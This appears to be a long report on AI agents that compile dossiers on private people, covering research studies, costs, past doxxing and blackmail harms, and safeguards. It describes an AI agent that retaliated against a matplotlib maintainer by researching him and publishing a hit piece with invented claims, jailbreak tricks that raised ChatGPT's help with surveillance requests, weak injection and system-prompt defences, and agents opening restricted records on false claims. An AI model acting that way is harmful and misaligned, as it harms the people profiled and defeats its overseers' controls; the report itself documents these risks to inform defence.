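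Of the volunteers, 27% thought the contents of their dossiers could seriously harm them or people close to them. The share could be higher among the general public, since people with dangerous secrets would probably not sign up for such a study, and about 50 of the people with dossiers never completed the evaluation. But it could also be lower, since some of the volunteers evidently write software and may leave more traces online than most people.

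The researchers also asked the volunteers, who had just read such a file about themselves, what AI assistants should do when someone requests a profile of a person. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) ("AI can now dox everyone") that 42% said assistants should usually refuse, 14% said they should usually help, and 44% took neither position. A rule of always refusing would also stop people from finding out what a stranger could learn about them, as the volunteers had just done.

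Paleka and colleagues withheld their agent because of the risk of misuse. They want AI companies to test new models for this ability before release, as the companies already do for hacking.

### Errors in the dossiers

爱范儿 reports that 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. In one case, the agent mistook a family's cat, which had its own Facebook account, for the volunteer's sister. In a more serious case, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could end a career.

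However, a closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers found that only about 3% of the statements were false, with another 2% that could not be settled either way. This is consistent with the 97%, because the dossiers were so long. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a dossier with *n* statements contains no error is

0.97<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that every statement is correct falls to 3% at 115 statements, and 12,800 words can contain many more than that. Even with half as many mistakes, a dossier agent could still get something wrong about nearly everyone.

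The volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do significant harm. If a dossier makes 300 checkable statements, about nine would be false, and about one of those nine could do significant harm. Over 10,000 dossiers, that comes to nearly 12,000 such statements, among some 2.9 million that are mostly true.

A reader who has confirmed 20 facts in a dossier is likely to believe the twenty-first without checking it, so a low error rate can make the remaining errors harder to catch. The volunteers could spot errors, such as a cat identified as a sister, because they knew their own lives. An employer who reads that an applicant inflates her achievements doesn't know her well enough to tell whether it is true, and may interview someone else rather than ask her.

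An agent's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. If it wrongly identifies a woman as the volunteer's sister, it may search for her employer and friends and attribute what it finds to the volunteer's family. IcebergExplorer can delete a fact that later evidence contradicts, but only if it finds such evidence.

### IcebergExplorer and its three tiers

Chen and colleagues published *Profiling for Pennies* in May 2026, seven months before the study by Paleka and colleagues. They compare a person's exposure to an iceberg and divide it into three tiers, according to how much work it takes to discover something:

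- **Direct identifiable information** is stated outright, and an ordinary search finds it. Examples are an email address, a phone number or a link to a profile.
- **Contextually inferred information** is not stated, but a single source strongly implies it. The caption in her sister's album, for example, implies that Weller had been away.
- **Aggregated mosaic information** comes only from combining several sources, none of which contains it. Weller's treatment for gambling belongs here, and so does the volunteer's affair in the later study.

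To test whether people share this sense of depth, researchers asked 60 participants how badly various discoveries would invade their privacy. Participants consistently rated facts from the third tier as the most invasive. But they disagreed about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Many people evidently object to the resulting picture without being sure that collecting the pieces was wrong. Solove's concept of aggregation describes the same difficulty.

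The researchers tested IcebergExplorer on 30 first authors from a computer science conference who had agreed to take part, giving it only each person's full name and main affiliation. For comparison, they gave the same task to human experts and to commercial models without the special software. Reviewers then checked every fact by hand.

| Method | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
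|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

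GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recalled no correct facts about these people from memory, so the danger to them came from what it could look up rather than from its training. With web search and reasoning, its answers were reliable, but it found only nine facts. The same model, run in a loop of searching, checking and searching again, found more than seven times as many, with the same accuracy and in about the same time.

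Chen and colleagues summarize their results as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. In their table, only the GPT-4o version is both that accurate and that fast, and it refused to profile 30% of the people. The version using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far less often but took 21 minutes, slightly longer than the human experts.

The Gemini version found about 89 correct facts and seven false ones per person, while the experts found 15 correct facts and no false ones. It scored 83% for finding a genuine photograph of the right person, compared with 40% for the experts. The gap in facts is probably smaller than it looks, because the software counts small details separately, such as attendance at a particular university, and a human may leave out many of these as too dull to record. But seven errors per person are a real disadvantage for anyone who needs to rely on the result.

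The researchers also tested the "deep research" modes of ordinary chatbots, in which a chatbot searches for several minutes and writes a long answer. Results varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3 made 19 claims per person, of which 78% were correct, while Meta AI made 18, of which fewer than 1% were correct. A customer couldn't have told from the length of the reports that one was almost entirely wrong.

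### Why the two studies' figures don't match up

IcebergExplorer's 93% and the later agent's 78% measure different things, so they don't show that IcebergExplorer performs better, though it cost a twentieth as much. The 93% is precision, while the 78% is much closer to recall, since it is the share of questions, fixed in advance, that the agent answered correctly. An agent that reported only a person's employer and job title, and always got them right, would have a precision of 100% but might not answer one question about family, relationships or home.

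Chen and colleagues didn't measure recall, because they had no complete list of what a search could have found about each author. The later study's closest equivalent to their 93% is a check of 20 dossiers, in which about 95% of statements were true, 3% false and 2% unclear. The slightly higher figure doesn't necessarily show an improvement, because the two studies' figures describe different people and different kinds of facts.

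The conference authors were easy targets because researchers have many reliable public records, such as publications and university pages. Chen and colleagues chose them for this reason and describe this as a worst case for privacy. A fact about someone's university is easier to find and confirm than the date a relationship began. Paleka and colleagues deliberately asked about family and relationships, and their agent could pay for commercial databases.

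The experts in the earlier study spent 18 minutes on each person, while the private investigators spent about four hours and had access to paid databases. Finding more facts than the experts mainly shows that software collects details faster. The stronger evidence that an agent can replace skilled work is that one matched the investigators on specific, intrusive questions, even though that study had few volunteers.

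An investigation costing under $3 produced a list of up to about 100 short facts, while one costing $100 produced a dossier of 12,800 words. Because the products differ, the price increase from May to December doesn't mean that such searches became more expensive. The later agent could do a lot on a small budget, as its $16 investigations show.

### The cost of profiling 10,000 people

The table multiplies each study's cost per person by 10,000, which is about the population of a small town or the number of people who might apply to a large employer in a few months.

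| Method | Cost per person | Cost for 10,000 people | Result for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, full dossier (volunteers' estimate) | $2,160 | $21.6 million | About 12,800 words |
| Investigators, four hours | $284 | $2.84 million | 55% of the set questions |
| Paleka's agent, full dossier | $100 | $1 million | About 12,800 words |
| Paleka's agent, larger search | $70 | $700,000 | 78% of the set questions |
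| Paleka's agent, small search | $16 | $160,000 | 55% of the set questions |
| IcebergExplorer | Under $3 | Under $30,000 | About 70 to 100 short facts |

These costs are scaled up linearly from small groups. They could be lower for people with few traces online, because the agent would run out of leads sooner, or higher for people with common names. Comparing the rows also doesn't reveal which method is the best value, because the results differ so much.

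The time matters as much as the money. Spending four hours on each of 10,000 people would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 22 investigators. Full dossiers at 30 hours each would take about 167 investigators a year. An organisation would struggle to hire that many people quietly, and some would refuse the work or talk about it, whereas someone with an AI agent only needs to run more copies of it.

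The table leaves out the cost of checking the dossiers. At 250 words a minute, one dossier takes about 51 minutes to read. Reading ten thousand would take more than 8,500 hours and cost over $600,000 at an investigator's rate, not including the time needed to verify any statements. Checking would therefore make the savings much smaller than the table indicates. Users who skip it keep nearly all of the savings, because the errors harm the people in the dossiers instead.

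Users can also save money by searching some people more thoroughly than others. A government looking for critics could spend $16 on each of 10,000 people, then order a full $100 dossier only for the 500 who looked most interesting. This would cost $210,000, about a fifth of the price of 10,000 dossiers. It would miss people whose secrets don't show up in a small search, but a government that previously investigated only 50 people might accept that.

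The hypothetical blackmailer who expects to gain $40 per person searched would profit from a $16 search by the agent if it found as many usable secrets as he had assumed, but he would lose money on a $70 search or a $100 dossier. On these assumptions, the full dossier is still too expensive for indiscriminate blackmail. But it is cheap for anyone interested in one particular person, such as a former partner or an opponent in a local election, because the same work would otherwise have cost more than $2,000.

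### Products already on offer or in testing

People can already use AI search tools to investigate someone, even if researchers don't release their agents. Chen and colleagues studied the reaction to a case in which such tools had combined scattered information about students. The discussion drew 2,159 comments, and many commenters felt violated and helpless, although much of the information, such as names and schools, was already public.

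Clearview AI, a face search company that sells mainly to police forces, is testing a tool called InquiryIQ. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the tool could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina), which draws on reporting by WIRED, says InquiryIQ would start from the face match and search the web for aliases, employers, addresses and social media accounts. A user could therefore investigate a stranger from a photo without knowing their name.

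Privacy experts worry that this would let the police look into far more people, and that the tool could combine facts about different people in one convincing profile. Starting from a face makes the second problem worse. If the face search picks the wrong man, the agent will look up that man's real employer, address and friends. These facts will agree with one another, so checking each against a second source won't reveal the mistake, and someone would have to go back to the original photograph to find it.

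Clearview replies that InquiryIQ is a prototype, that it has not released the tool to the police, and that a human would have to verify the results. It calls the tool an "analyst assistant" that would take over repetitive searching, and argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found something. The argument about records has some force, because a detective's browsing often leaves no usable record. A complete log could show a defence lawyer where a false lead entered the investigation, provided that the police kept the log and handed it over. The promise of human verification is less reassuring, because the tool is supposed to save investigators time and careful checking would use up much of the time saved.

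Whitebridge AI already sells "reputation reports" about people with an online presence to anyone who pays. According to *Whitebridge.ai*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, the reports include social media data, photographs, news reports, "hidden profiles" and "negative press", along with a list of supposed personality traits and suggested topics of conversation. A background check searches for adult, criminal, "toxic", political or religious content connected with the person. EU law counts religion and political opinion among the special categories of data that need extra protection.

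Critics on the forum say that AI invented some of the information in the reports, and that the company frightens people with their own data and then charges them to see it. The company's advertising promises to "find everything about you online" and invites people to look up themselves, their partner or their "prospects". Looking yourself up is easy to defend, because you can recognise errors and may learn what to remove. That defence doesn't cover a report on a partner or business contact, who may never find out that it exists.

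One forum member argued that people are safe if they avoid using their real names and posting personal details. Another answered that caution might not help if the tool makes up what it can't find. The second argument is stronger, at least for the personality traits, because a company that promises a list of traits for everyone has to fill it in even for a person who has posted almost nothing. The critics don't give an error rate, so we can't compare Whitebridge's reports with the research dossiers, in which 3% of statements were false. A customer who orders a report on a new tenant or a date can't make that comparison either.

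## How found facts have been used against people

Most of the documented harm was done without dossier agents, by people who used leaked files, purchased records and ordinary software to help them expose, blackmail or kill others. AI is known to have done the searching in only a few cases, all of them recent. The older cases show what people do with an embarrassing fact or a home address.

### The AOL search logs

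In August 2006, researchers at the internet company AOL published 20 million web searches made by about 657,000 Americans over three months. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but it used the same number for all of that user's searches. Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced one of these users for the New York Times article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. She had searched for landscapers in her town, homes sold in her neighbourhood and several people with the same surname. The reporters used these searches and phone listings to find her. She was a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers and agreed to talk about them.

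She had also searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, because she looked up illnesses for worried friends. Anyone reading the list would have thought she was ill herself, and an insurer would have had no reason to suspect otherwise.

AOL deleted the file within days, but people had already copied it. Bloggers claimed to have identified more users, and programmers built websites where anyone could browse the searches for funny or shocking ones. AOL apologised to the widow, and its spokesman added, "There is not a whole lot we can do." As far as anyone reported, she lost no money or job. The harm to her was that strangers could now read three months of what she had typed at home.

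### Blackmail after the Ashley Madison leak

Publication causes the harm in a case like hers, whereas a blackmailer earns money only while the people who matter to the victim don't know. In July 2015 hackers announced that they had broken into the Canadian company behind Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and demanded that it close the site. When it refused, they published details of about 36 million accounts.

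OAIC's *Joint investigation of Ashley Madison* (2016), which Australia's privacy regulator conducted with its Canadian counterpart, describes what the leaked files contained. Profiles included birth dates, postcodes and sexual wishes. The files also gave the real names and billing addresses of users who had bought something on the site. A user who had paid nothing and signed up with an anonymous email address might not have been identifiable. People who had left the site could still be exposed, because the company kept information from deactivated and deleted profiles.

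Within a week of the leak, Toronto police had confirmed several attempts at extortion. The Washington Times (2015) reported that one blackmailer wanted nearly $300 in bitcoin and advised his victim to "consider how expensive a divorce lawyer is". SANS Internet Storm Center's *Do Extortionists Get Paid?* reproduces an email whose sender claimed to have found the victim's Facebook page and threatened to write to his friends there and possibly his employer. Blackmailers could take the secret from the leaked files and use Facebook to find the people the victim was hiding it from. Paying bought no real protection, since anyone else could download the files and make the same threat.

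Some victims paid anyway. SANS Internet Storm Center found payments of at least 11 bitcoin, then worth about $2,700, to two of the blackmailers' addresses. Cloudmark, an email security company, searched the public record of bitcoin transactions for the exact sum that one campaign had demanded, roughly $240. It found 67 matches, more than chance would explain, and estimated that perhaps 40% of them, or about 27 payments worth some $6,400 in total, came from victims.

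This is a poor return on 36 million accounts, but the blackmailer had hardly any costs. He only had to download the files, extract the email addresses and send a standard message. If one recipient in 10,000 paid $240, each email would have earned 2.4 cents, far more than a bulk email costs. Researching each recipient first, at about $3 each with IcebergExplorer, would have been worthwhile only if it persuaded at least one more recipient in 80 to pay. Naming the recipient's wife and her workplace might well persuade that many.

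Toronto police also said that at least two people may have killed themselves after the leak, according to SBS's *'Two commit suicide' after Ashley Madison hack*. The police were right to be cautious, since a suicide rarely has a single cause. *New Extortion Campaign Threatens Victims of the 2015 Ashley Madison Breach*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes another round of threats about five years later. Trend Micro could not tell whether the new senders had the data, but a frightened victim can't tell either, so a bluff may work just as well.

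### The priest and the dating app

In July 2021 The Pillar, an American Catholic news site, reported on a priest who held a senior post at the US bishops' conference. It had obtained commercial records of signals from phone apps, including Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men. The records had no names, but The Pillar found a phone that regularly appeared at the conference's offices and staff residence, and at addresses connected with the priest and his family. It concluded that the phone was his. The phone's records showed frequent use of Grindr over parts of three years, and visits to gay bars. The priest resigned shortly before the article appeared.

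The Pillar argued that the story mattered because the priest had promised celibacy and helped coordinate the church's response to sexual abuse. Critics objected that the article discussed legal dating between adults alongside the abuse of children, even though The Pillar said it had no evidence that he had contacted minors.

In 2023 The Washington Post reported that a Catholic group in Colorado had spent at least $4 million on data from dating apps and shared what it learned about priests with bishops. Such information can harm a priest even if nobody publishes it, because a bishop who receives it can pass him over for promotion.

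### The attacks in Minnesota

A home address can be the most dangerous item in a dossier, even though it isn't embarrassing. On 14 June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer went to the homes of Minnesota politicians at night. He shot and wounded a state senator and his wife, then killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband. Court documents describe notebooks with the names of dozens of officials and a list of 11 people-search services.

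The list is good evidence that the suspect meant to use such services, but not that one of them supplied the addresses he went to. Press reports found that both politicians' addresses had also appeared on official or campaign web pages. Investigators also didn't need to assume he used AI to explain how he chose his route, since finding one politician's house by hand takes a few minutes.

Extremist groups also collect addresses for doxxing, which means publishing someone's address or other private details, usually so that others can harass them. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Continuing Threat of Doxing as an Extremist Tactic* describes a doxxing forum that an associate of a neo-Nazi leader helped to run. The forum assisted swatting attacks, in which a caller reports an invented emergency so that armed police rush to the victim's home. The person who posts an address may never meet the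 person who uses it, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

### AI tools for harassment

The clearest evidence of AI-assisted doxxing comes from a far-right message board. As Antipov reported in August 2026, the research group Open Measures found that users of the board had discussed at least three AI doxxing tools since October 2025. The tools' makers had connected existing language models to collections of leaked data. One maker claimed his tool could write a full dossier from a single request. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals.

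Open Measures found only four dossiers, but there may be others it could not find. The board's users warned one another that the models confused different people and made up details, but harassers, like blackmailers, lose little from such mistakes.

Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes tools that sellers advertise to violent extremist groups. The seller of one tool promised that it could "dox in seconds" and offered several subscription tiers. Another tool, still in development, was to include an assistant that scans databases for "victims". The advertisements don't show how many customers the sellers have or whether the products work. Neves also finds that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI.

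Criminals may not have got very far with AI either. OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 covered three romance scams and four covert influence operations, and CyberScoop notes that some of the people running them used ChatGPT to automate isolated tasks. In one Cambodian scam, humans and AI both wrote to victims. But OpenAI can only see its own products, so its report covers little of what criminals do with open models on their own computers. WeLiveSecurity's *AI-powered OSINT*, from the security company ESET, argues that AI has largely removed the work of researching victims. Its examples, such as a fraudulent email that mentions a child's school, describe what a fraudster could do.

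The tools exist, and a few people have used them against real targets, but nobody has shown that AI-researched doxxing or blackmail is common. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it is rare, because people who pay a blackmailer want the fact kept secret and seldom go to the police, and those who do may not know how the blackmailer found it.

### An agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. He had rejected the agent's code because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent went through his earlier work, searched the web for personal information and wrote a 1,100-word post accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice. It put a hostile interpretation on ordinary facts and some invented ones, and seems to have found no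 secrets.

The programmer's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. These comments mostly appeared where people had a link to the agent's post but not to his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

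The agent's activity record shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack published eight hours in. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. A person is unlikely to have typed every instruction, but the operator could have told the agent beforehand to hit back at anyone who got in its way. The programmer was unusually well prepared. He could recognise an AI agent, had already removed his details from data brokers, and was able to spend hours that day writing a reply. A teacher or shopkeeper might have thought an obsessive stranger was after them.

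### Government screening

Governments have more staff than a message board and can do more to the people they find. In February 2025 OpenAI reported a Chinese tool, nicknamed Peer Review, for collecting anti-Chinese posts from social media in real time. Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* reports that it ran on an open model from Meta, and that OpenAI noticed it only because the developers had used OpenAI's products to fix their code. A year later OpenAI described a Chinese campaign against critics abroad that used ChatGPT partly to keep track of its work. According to Joe Pags, an American talk-radio site, the campaign still involved hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, and one participant described forging US court documents to get a dissident's account removed.

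American officials also screen people by what they post online. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. It is unclear how much of this review AI has done since. At a trial that July, a senior immigration official testified that analysts had been given more than 5,000 names, most of them from a private website that profiles pro-Palestinian students and academics. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 of them. A dossier agent, at $16 per person, could have searched for all 5,000 for about $80,000.

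*ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the US immigration agency hired a company to keep its officers from being identified online. Some people worry that the agency could use the same technology to find employees who talk to the press, but no such use has been recorded so far.

### Discrimination

Employers seldom explain a rejection, so individual cases of discrimination are hard to prove. To get around this, the economists Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong sent applications from invented candidates to more than 4,000 American employers. The applications didn't mention religion or sexual orientation, but an employer who looked the candidate up would find a social media profile that did.

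Acquisti and Fong found no clear difference nationwide in interview invitations between Muslim and Christian candidates or between gay and straight ones. In the ten most Republican states, however, employers invited about 17% of the Christian candidates and 2% of the Muslim ones. There were fairly few applications in those states, so the exact gap is uncertain. Acquisti and Fong also estimated that at most a third of the employers looked candidates up online. If software looked up every applicant automatically, more employers would see such facts, and some would act on them.

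Companies can also discriminate using scores, without anyone reading a profile. Chen (2026) reports in *AI Profiling Builds Scores From 150+ Data Points* that the Dutch data protection authority has warned that debt collectors use AI to rank people without human review. The authority considers this practice potentially discriminatory.

### What studies of self-censorship measured

People can also be harmed without anyone looking them up, if they keep quiet in case somebody does. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". The best measurements of this self-censorship come from after June 2013, when newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was monitoring.

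The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months. Visits fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, while other groups of articles showed no similar fall. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so many of the people who stopped had probably done nothing wrong. Some of the fall could reflect changes in the news.

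Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get them into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of someone they knew. Americans searched less for terms that might get them into trouble. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. The second result is more relevant here because a person too embarrassed to look up a symptom may see a doctor too late.

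Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State, after reminding some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. Among those reminded, people who thought most Americans disagreed with them became less willing to give their opinion. She measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do.

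All three studies concern government surveillance, so they don't show how people behave when a neighbour or employer can order a dossier on them. The effect could be smaller, since a neighbour can't imprison anyone, or larger, since most people have more to hide from their neighbours than from the security services. Some newer evidence comes from American unions, which sued over the visa screening in October 2025 and said that members had deleted posts or stopped posting. This is testimony from one side of a lawsuit, and it doesn't show how common the behaviour is in the population.

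### Fraud checks and personal safety

Many people look others up for good reasons. A bank compares a loan application with public records to catch false identities, and a tenant can check that the man asking for a deposit owns the flat. Someone who has met a stranger online can search for his photograph and find that it shows somebody else. In these cases the searcher has one question about a person who wants their money or trust, and can stop once it is answered.

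Searches done for safety can also harm people. Tea, an American app, lets women warn one another about men they have dated and look up a man's background. In July 2025 a breach exposed about 72,000 of its images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had sent in to prove who they were. The men discussed on the app had little chance to answer a false accusation. Both problems come from storing the information where thousands of other people can reach it, and neither makes it wrong to check a date's criminal record.

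### The Epstein Files Engine

Searching for journalism is easier to justify than most private searching, because it can reveal what powerful people have hidden from everybody. It also requires looking for facts that its subjects want to keep quiet. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein, with some 200,000 images and more than 1,000 recordings. Nobody could read all of it, and a keyword search helps only reporters who already know which words to try.

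*Epstein Files Engine* describes a New York Times search agent that turned a reporter's question into database queries. It ran them on the released files, the newspaper's archive and a list of other outlets' headlines, then wrote an answer that cited the documents. More than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions between February and mid-June. At least 20 of roughly 60 longer reports on particular subjects contributed to published stories.

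Reporters used the tool much as a blackmailer would use a dossier agent, to ask who knew whom, when two people had been in contact and which payments nobody had reported. In one case it compared writing styles to suggest who had written an anonymous document. The same technique can be used for journalism or prying, so the difference must lie in whom the reporters investigated and what they did with the answers.

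Many of the people in the published stories had power or a public position. They included the top lawyer at Goldman Sachs, who left after her ties to Epstein became public, and prominent people at Harvard. The Times told its reporters to distrust any statistics from the tool, check every finding against the original documents, and add their own reporting. Most leads failed these checks, and many of the failed leads concerned living people and unproven allegations. If the tool had published its own answers, as the agent in the matplotlib case did, those people would have had to defend themselves against accusations that the newspaper couldn't support.

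The people who built and used the tool wrote the paper, which counts stories but not mistakes. It also describes how the software that looked for duplicate pages sometimes found the same page released twice with different parts blacked out, so that a name hidden in one copy was legible in the other. This is valuable if the name is a banker's, but it could do harm if the name is a victim's. The engine had no instructions to recover blacked-out text, and its output to reporters included this fact, but an editor still had to decide what to do with a name that turned up this way.

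The Pillar could say it met the same tests, since its subject held high office, an outside firm checked the data, and editors decided the story was worth publishing. But the Times's stories were about people who had helped a sex offender or benefited from knowing him. The priest's dating was legal, and The Pillar had no evidence that it harmed anyone. Many Catholics care that he broke his promise, which gives The Pillar some reason to tell them, but that doesn't obviously justify buying location records that also covered other users of the app, who had made no such promise.

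An activist's project from December 2025 is harder to judge. AI Human Story's *What Happened After the Pink Power Ranger Deleted the Far‐Right Dating Apps* describes a presentation in Hamburg by a woman who had used AI chatbots to talk to members of three connected far-right dating and networking platforms, and who showed the audience data she had collected. The public has good reason to know how such platforms work and who runs them. But an ordinary member looking for a partner is in a different position from the organisers, however unpleasant his politics, and she could have explained the platforms without identifying him.

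## Safeguards in AI models and online platforms

Companies that run AI models could stop some of these investigations before they cause harm. They can set rules for users, train a model to refuse, limit what it can search, watch accounts for misuse, and test how well it profiles people before releasing it. Websites can make the data they hold harder to collect. Most of these measures also hinder people with good reasons to search.

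### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users of its Claude models from trying to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity", or from compiling dossiers, if the purpose is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect eight days later for ChatGPT and its other products, forbid attempts to aggregate, monitor or profile "individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization".

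Anthropic's rule depends mainly on the user's purpose, and OpenAI's on the subject's permission. A man trying to find a former wife in hiding would break both. A reporter investigating a banker could rely on Anthropic's exemption for journalism, provided that the work isn't a cover for one of the forbidden purposes. OpenAI has no general exemption for journalists, though it can grant exceptions to particular partners. OpenAI's rule also leaves open what counts as private. Anna Weller's race result is clearly public, but an agent could also use public pages to conclude that she was treated for gambling, which is clearly private.

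Anthropic also requires that when Claude recommends whom to hire or reject, employers have a qualified person review the recommendation and tell the applicant that AI was involved. But it exempts research and summaries that only inform someone else's decision. An employer who orders a report on each applicant and then decides personally whom to reject may therefore not have to tell applicants about the reports. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* separately bars people from using agents to track others covertly or to build profiles around sensitive characteristics.

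### How ChatGPT answered surveillance requests

Some people ignore usage policies, so companies also train their models to refuse requests that violate them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), published in October, measured how often ChatGPT refused. Between March and May 2026, Hussain submitted 110 requests to the public web version, each in a new session without logging in. Half the requests were plain instructions that an ordinary user might type, and half used known tricks for getting past refusals. Hussain then read every reply and judged whether it gave substantive help.

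| Requests | Number | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 33 (60%) |
| With tricks | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| **All, by subject** | 110 | 73 (66%) |
| Several kinds of surveillance combined | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Cameras, sensors and other equipment | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Targeting individuals | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Inferring private attributes | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 11 (65%) |
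| Automated monitoring systems | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 (44%) |

In response to one plain request about profiling an individual, ChatGPT explained how to compare public records, social media and data brokers' listings to work out someone's likely address and daily routine. Because the model helped with nearly all the combined requests, Hussain thinks it failed to detect the added risk of combining harmless capabilities. This is another example of the aggregation problem, although 12 requests are too few to prove much.

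Hussain scored each reply as help or no help, so the study gives no rate for partial help. Full instructions with a warning at the end counted as help. Three replies to the requests with tricks contained a refusal and then working code for a narrower version of the task. Two standard automated graders didn't rate replies of this kind as harmful, so a company that relies on such graders could overestimate how well its model refuses.

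Hussain developed the requests by trial and error, kept tricks that had worked in a pilot, and warns that the rates describe only this set. The 71% for targeting individuals is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps stalkers. Most requests asked for a paragraph of advice or a piece of code, which is far less than a finished dossier on a real person. OpenAI also doesn't show users of the free site exactly which model version they are using, so nobody can repeat the test precisely.

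Requests for a finished profile seem to meet more resistance. *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues (February 2026), reports that Claude and ChatGPT's deep research mode often refused to profile people who had agreed to it, even when told of their consent. The paper gives no refusal rate. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' agent, IcebergExplorer, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, refused to profile only one of 30 conference authors and none of 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. The agent that Lermen and colleagues ran on the scientists' interviews named nobody in 22 of 33 cases, but they don't separate refusals from cases where it had no answer.

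### Why refusal is hard

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find whatever it can about Anna Weller, deputy head of a secondary school. The request could come from a former husband, a reporter looking into the school's finances, or Weller herself, who wants to know what parents could find. All three may use the same words. The chatbot could ask for a reason, but the husband can claim to be a reporter or Weller.

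A model that refuses all three protects her from the husband but doesn't help the other two. If it helps anyone who gives a good reason, it mostly stops people who admit to a bad reason or lie poorly. A company could ask people to prove their identity before they search for themselves, but it would then have to collect identity documents, which can leak, as they did in the breach at the dating-safety app Tea.

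Each step of an investigation also looks harmless on its own. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method consists of summarising profiles, comparing texts and ranking candidates, which recruiters and librarians do every day. A model given only one of these tasks has little basis for refusing it. Determined users can also evade refusals.

### Standing instructions and search tools

Companies that build products on a model can add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions for every request. Chen and colleagues wrote one that told the model to refuse privacy-related tasks, and tested it on four stages of IcebergExplorer's work, from scoring search results to reasoning about what to look for next. They used four models and 389 to 586 requests per stage. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the instructions blocked nothing. In the remaining one, GPT-4o failed to complete 6.88%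 of the reasoning requests, or about 35 of 510. Some of these failures may have been badly formatted answers, which the researchers also counted as successful defences.

They also tested a defence in which people add text to their own web pages that tells an AI model to ignore its task or gives it false facts. This worked in at most 0.23% of cases. Better wording might work more often, but these results don't justify relying on either defence.

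Restricting the search tool looks more promising because it supplies most of the facts. A provider could, for example, leave people-search sites out of its results or interrupt a session after dozens of searches about one private person. Chen and colleagues suggest filters that detect this pattern, though they didn't test any. Such limits would affect only people who use the provider's own search tool, and a developer can connect the model to a different one.

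Providers have to check what an agent does as well as what it writes. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gives examples from tests in which agents could look up confidential records. One model stated a condition for opening a client's sensitive financial profile, then opened it without checking that the condition was met. Another fetched a restricted patient record because the user claimed to be a senior doctor. A record system that checked the user's credentials would have stopped both lookups, even if the model had agreed to them.

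### Monitoring accounts

A company can see patterns across hundreds of requests that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found and banned between January and July 2026. One commercial operator gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. Anthropic says it caught this operation at the pilot stage. The report also describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious affairs. The work once took many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

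In another operation, which Anthropic links to the Chinese government, the user had Claude turn conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment because of money trouble or separation from their families. Claude's training led it to refuse several requests that sounded sinister, for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake identities, but it did the profiling. Monitoring stopped that only after Claude had done much of the work.

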